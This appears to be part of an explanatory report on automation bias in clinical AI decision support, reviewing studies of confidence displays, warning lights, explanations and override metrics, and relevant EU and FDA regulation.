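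Doctors could misread a differential diagnosis in the same way. Suppose a system labels a torn aorta "unlikely" when its probability is 3%. A doctor who takes this to mean 0.1% will skip the scan, although 3% is well above the 1% threshold in the earlier example. A doctor who takes it to mean 20% will order the scan, but might also withhold blood thinners from a patient who is probably having a heart attack.

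Developers could give each word a fixed range, such as 60–80% for "likely", but doctors would have to know the ranges. Printing the percentage beside the word is safer, though *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that people often reason badly with probabilities, for example by ignoring how common something was to begin with.

### A traffic light for each recommendation

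*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tests a display designed to make errors in AI advice easier to catch. The same researchers had earlier planted errors in GPT-4o's advice to physicians in Pakistan. In the new trial, 72 physicians with AI training worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained serious planted errors.

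The control group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw two cues:

- ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests
- a percentage rating of the particular recommendation, with a red, orange or green light

The rating came from Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, according to the trial's registration by Lahore University of Management Sciences. Each model rated its confidence in the recommendation, and the average set the color of the light. The light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, green if it was 100%, and orange in between. If the usual accuracy were 85%, for example, an average of 80% would give a red light, and an average of 97% would still give only orange. Green lights were probably rare, so the display worked mainly as a warning.

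Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning, with a 95% interval from 1.4 to 13.9. This is good evidence that the display helped with these cases, but the benefit could be anywhere from slight to large. The score covers all six cases, so if the whole gain came from the three with planted errors, the gain on those three would be about 15 points.

The trial can't show which cue worked, because the same physicians saw both. The accuracy figure might have made them more careful with every recommendation, or the light might have shown them which ones to check. To separate the effects, the researchers would have needed two more groups, one seeing only the accuracy figure and one seeing only the light. Any warning light might also make physicians think harder, even if its color is random. A group shown random colors would have tested that.

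Planted errors may also be easier to flag than real ones. The researchers put these errors into the advice, so ChatGPT-5.1, one of the three models rating it, would probably have given them a low rating. When a model makes its own mistake, it may well rate it highly, and other models may make the same mistake. The light beside a wrong diagnosis would then be orange or green.

### Overall accuracy or accuracy on similar cases

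A system could instead show how often it has been right on past cases like the current one. Gurney, Behzad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence Scores*, recommend this to designers of medical software, based on an experiment with 272 participants. They report that stating the system's overall accuracy did not improve decisions, but showing its record on similar cases did, especially when the AI was confident but wrong.

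*Beyond Predictions*, the 2025 paper by four of the same researchers, evidently describes the same experiment. The participants were American adults recruited online, not as clinicians. They guessed whether a person earned more than $80,000 a year, given facts such as age, education and job. Each participant made 40 guesses, and the AI was right on 32 of them.

The researchers produced the record on similar cases by training a second model to predict when the first would be wrong. The second model sorted people into groups, and the display showed how often the first had been right for the person's group.

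| What participants saw | Average share of guesses correct |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| The AI's answer | 79.0% |
| The answer and the AI's overall accuracy (80%) | 79.6% |
| The answer and its confidence | 82.5% |
| The answer, overall accuracy and accuracy for similar people | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without the AI. They also beat the AI's 80%, so they must have rejected some of its wrong answers. But the plain confidence score did at least as well as the record on similar cases, so this experiment is no reason to replace the score with the record.

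The results for wrong answers don't fit the 2026 article's claim well. The next table shows how the two displays changed the odds that a participant followed the AI, compared with seeing only its answer. A value of 2 means the odds doubled.

| | Confidence shown | Accuracy for similar people shown |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| AI wrong, with low confidence | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| AI wrong, with high confidence | 2.8 | 1.9 |

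Both displays made people more likely to follow the AI when it was wrong and its confidence score was high. Showing the record on similar cases seemed to do less harm than showing the confidence score, but Behzad and colleagues found no significant difference between them. The best argument for showing the record is that it might warn people when the confidence score is misleading. The experiment couldn't test this because the researchers had chosen cases in which the two numbers were both high or both low.

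Participants learned after every guess whether they had been right, which doctors rarely do. A hospital would also need enough past cases of each kind to estimate the system's accuracy. If a system had been right for 14 of 20 similar patients, its true accuracy for such patients could plausibly be from 46% to 88%.

### Explanations

Another way to help doctors judge advice is to show them the reasons for it. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this in *JAMA* in 2023 with clinicians from hospitals in 13 US states. The clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused patients' breathing failure. Some of the AI's predictions were systematically biased, and some clinicians saw an explanation based on the patient's X-ray. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* gives the results:

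| | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard AI | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased AI | 61.7% | 63.9% |

Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. The biased predictions lowered their accuracy by about 11 percentage points, and adding explanations raised it by only about two, a difference that could be due to chance. Two thirds of the clinicians hadn't known that an AI could be systematically biased against certain groups of patients, so they may not have known what to look for in the explanations.

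The type of explanation can matter more when the advice is right than when it is wrong. In a study of 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists, a simulated AI gave advice on eight chest X-rays. It supported the advice either with a local explanation, which marked the important part of the image, or with a global one, which showed similar images from earlier cases. Applied Radiology's *Study Says Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* (2024) reports these accuracies:

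| | Local explanation | Global explanation |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| AI wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

Neither type of explanation protected physicians from wrong advice. Physicians accepted or rejected advice faster with local explanations, whether the advice was right or wrong. Compared with the other type, local explanations raised accuracy by 7.5 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 2.5 when it was wrong. On these figures, they give higher accuracy overall if the AI is right more than a quarter of the time. The reported comparison has no group without explanations, so it doesn't show whether either type is better than none.

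A 2026 study led by Filippo Pesapane at the European Institute of Oncology in Milan found a much larger benefit. Six radiologists read 200 mammograms three times, at least a month apart: first alone, then with an AI, and then with the AI and heatmaps showing which areas had influenced it. The researchers changed 30% of the AI's suggestions by one category. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that heatmaps roughly halved how often the altered suggestions misled the radiologists. The rate fell from 36.1% to 17.8% when the suggestion came before the radiologist's own reading, and from 33.9% to 17.2% when it came afterwards.

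The radiologists always saw the heatmaps last, so some of the improvement may be due to practice. By then, they were reading the same mammograms for the third time and had already worked with the AI once. The heatmaps may also have made the altered suggestions easier to catch than real AI mistakes. If the heatmaps still came from the AI's original analysis, they might not have matched the category the researchers substituted, and a careful radiologist could have noticed. When an AI makes a real mistake, its heatmap comes from the same faulty analysis and may fit the wrong answer. That may have been the case in Jabbour's study, where explanations did little to protect clinicians.

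The Milan researchers suggest that radiologists read each image before seeing the AI's suggestion. Their figures only weakly support this, since the altered suggestions misled radiologists about as often whether or not they had read the image first.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) compared explanations with probabilities, using visual puzzles rather than medical cases. People who saw an explanation written by a language model agreed with 84.2% of the AI's right answers and recovered from 16.2% of its wrong ones. People who saw a probability agreed with 75.8% of the right answers and recovered from 37.5% of the wrong ones. If recovering means reaching the right answer, explanations lead to higher accuracy than probabilities only when the AI is right more than about 72% of the time. Most of the improvement over people working alone came from seeing the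 AI's answer. Adding an explanation or a probability did not measurably raise accuracy further.

### Counting overrides

An override is a case in which a doctor rejects the software's advice. A fall in overrides can look like progress, and Yu and colleagues report a very large one, from 87.64% to 33.29%, after they developed a scoring system that uses confidence. But no doctor made any of these decisions. The researchers had the language model Qwen 2.5 diagnose 6,689 past cases of cardiovascular disease, and counted an override whenever a formula gave the answer too low a score:

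score = a × confidence + b × similarity + c × length

The confidence term is the model's stated confidence, rescaled to run from 0.5 to 1. The similarity term measures how closely the answer matches the diagnosis in the patient's record, and the length term favors answers of 30 to 100 characters. The weights and the passing score depend on the model's own rating of how clear its explanation was. The override rate fell as the researchers adjusted these settings.

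For answers that the model rated as well explained, the weights were 0.5 for confidence, 0.3 for similarity to the recorded diagnosis and 0.2 for length, and the passing score was 0.55. An answer with a confidence of 0.9, a similarity of only 0.1 and a suitable length (which scores 1) would score 0.45 + 0.03 + 0.20 = 0.68 and pass, although it barely resembles the recorded diagnosis.

The formula "overrode" 99.3% of answers with a stated confidence of 70–79%, but only 1.7% of those at 90–99%. Yu and colleagues take this as evidence that well-calibrated confidence increases clinicians' trust. But confidence is part of the formula, so more confident answers were bound to pass more often. The formula also couldn't guide a doctor with a new patient, who has no recorded diagnosis to compare with the model's answer.

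Even if real doctors had produced the same fall in rejections, it wouldn't show that care had improved. With 1,000 patients, they would have accepted about 667 of the system's diagnoses instead of about 124. If the system is right for 900 of the patients, all 667 could be right, and the change is probably good. If it is right for only 500, at least 167 of the 667 must be wrong, whereas all of the original 124 could have been right.

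A doctor with perfect judgment would override 10% of the advice from the more accurate system and 50% of the advice from the other, so the best override rate depends on how often the system is wrong. Which advice doctors reject also matters, and a hospital could measure this with the correction and resistance rates from the previous section.

### Legal requirements

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of high-risk AI to supply it in a form that lets the people overseeing it understand its limits, interpret its output correctly and remain aware that they may rely on it too much (automation bias). The article doesn't require a confidence score.

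These duties don't yet apply to AI in medical devices. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in July, amended the AI Act, and the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules* gives the new deadline as 2 August 2028, a year later than before. MedTech Europe (2026), the industry's trade association, lobbied unsuccessfully for the amendment to handle the requirements entirely through medical-device law. The duties may still change before 2028, because the European Commission proposed in December 2025 to make device law the main framework for medical AI, according to Taylor Wessing's *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026).

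*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the law's focus on developers neglects two causes of automation bias, the system's design and the setting where people use it. It also argues that the duty to enable awareness of this bias is hard to enforce. Awareness may not be enough anyway. In the 2025 trial with GPT-4o, physicians given some wrong advice scored lower despite their AI training.

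In the United States, some decision-support software is exempt from regulation as a medical device. One condition of the exemption is that a doctor can independently review the basis for each recommendation and so need not rely mainly on the software. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) interprets this condition in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance issued on 29 January. Under the guidance, automation bias includes both following wrong advice and failing to act because the software gave no prompt.

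The FDA considers automation bias worse in emergencies, when doctors have little time to consider other information, so software for urgent decisions can't qualify for the exemption. A program that checks patients' records for signs of a heart attack or sepsis and alerts a doctor is therefore a medical device. Any program that analyzes scans is also a medical device. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls the FDA's position controversial, because doctors make urgent decisions all the time and the only evidence the agency cites on automation bias is a 2004 article from an aerospace institute.

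For exempt software, the FDA recommends telling doctors in plain language how the developers built and tested it, and for which groups of patients its performance is untested or varies widely. The FDA also recommends that the software flag missing or unexpected data for the individual patient. These flags would help with some failures seen in hospitals, such as scores calculated without recent laboratory results. But the guidance doesn't mention calibration, so a developer could follow its recommendations without checking it.

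Cooley explains that the FDA's 2022 guidance required software to offer more than one option to be exempt from regulation. Under the new version, the agency doesn't intend to regulate a program that uses symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values to suggest a single diagnosis, if the alternatives are "highly improbable" and the program meets the other conditions. If developers use the program's own probabilities to decide whether the alternatives are that improbable, an overconfident program will omit them more often than a well-calibrated one.
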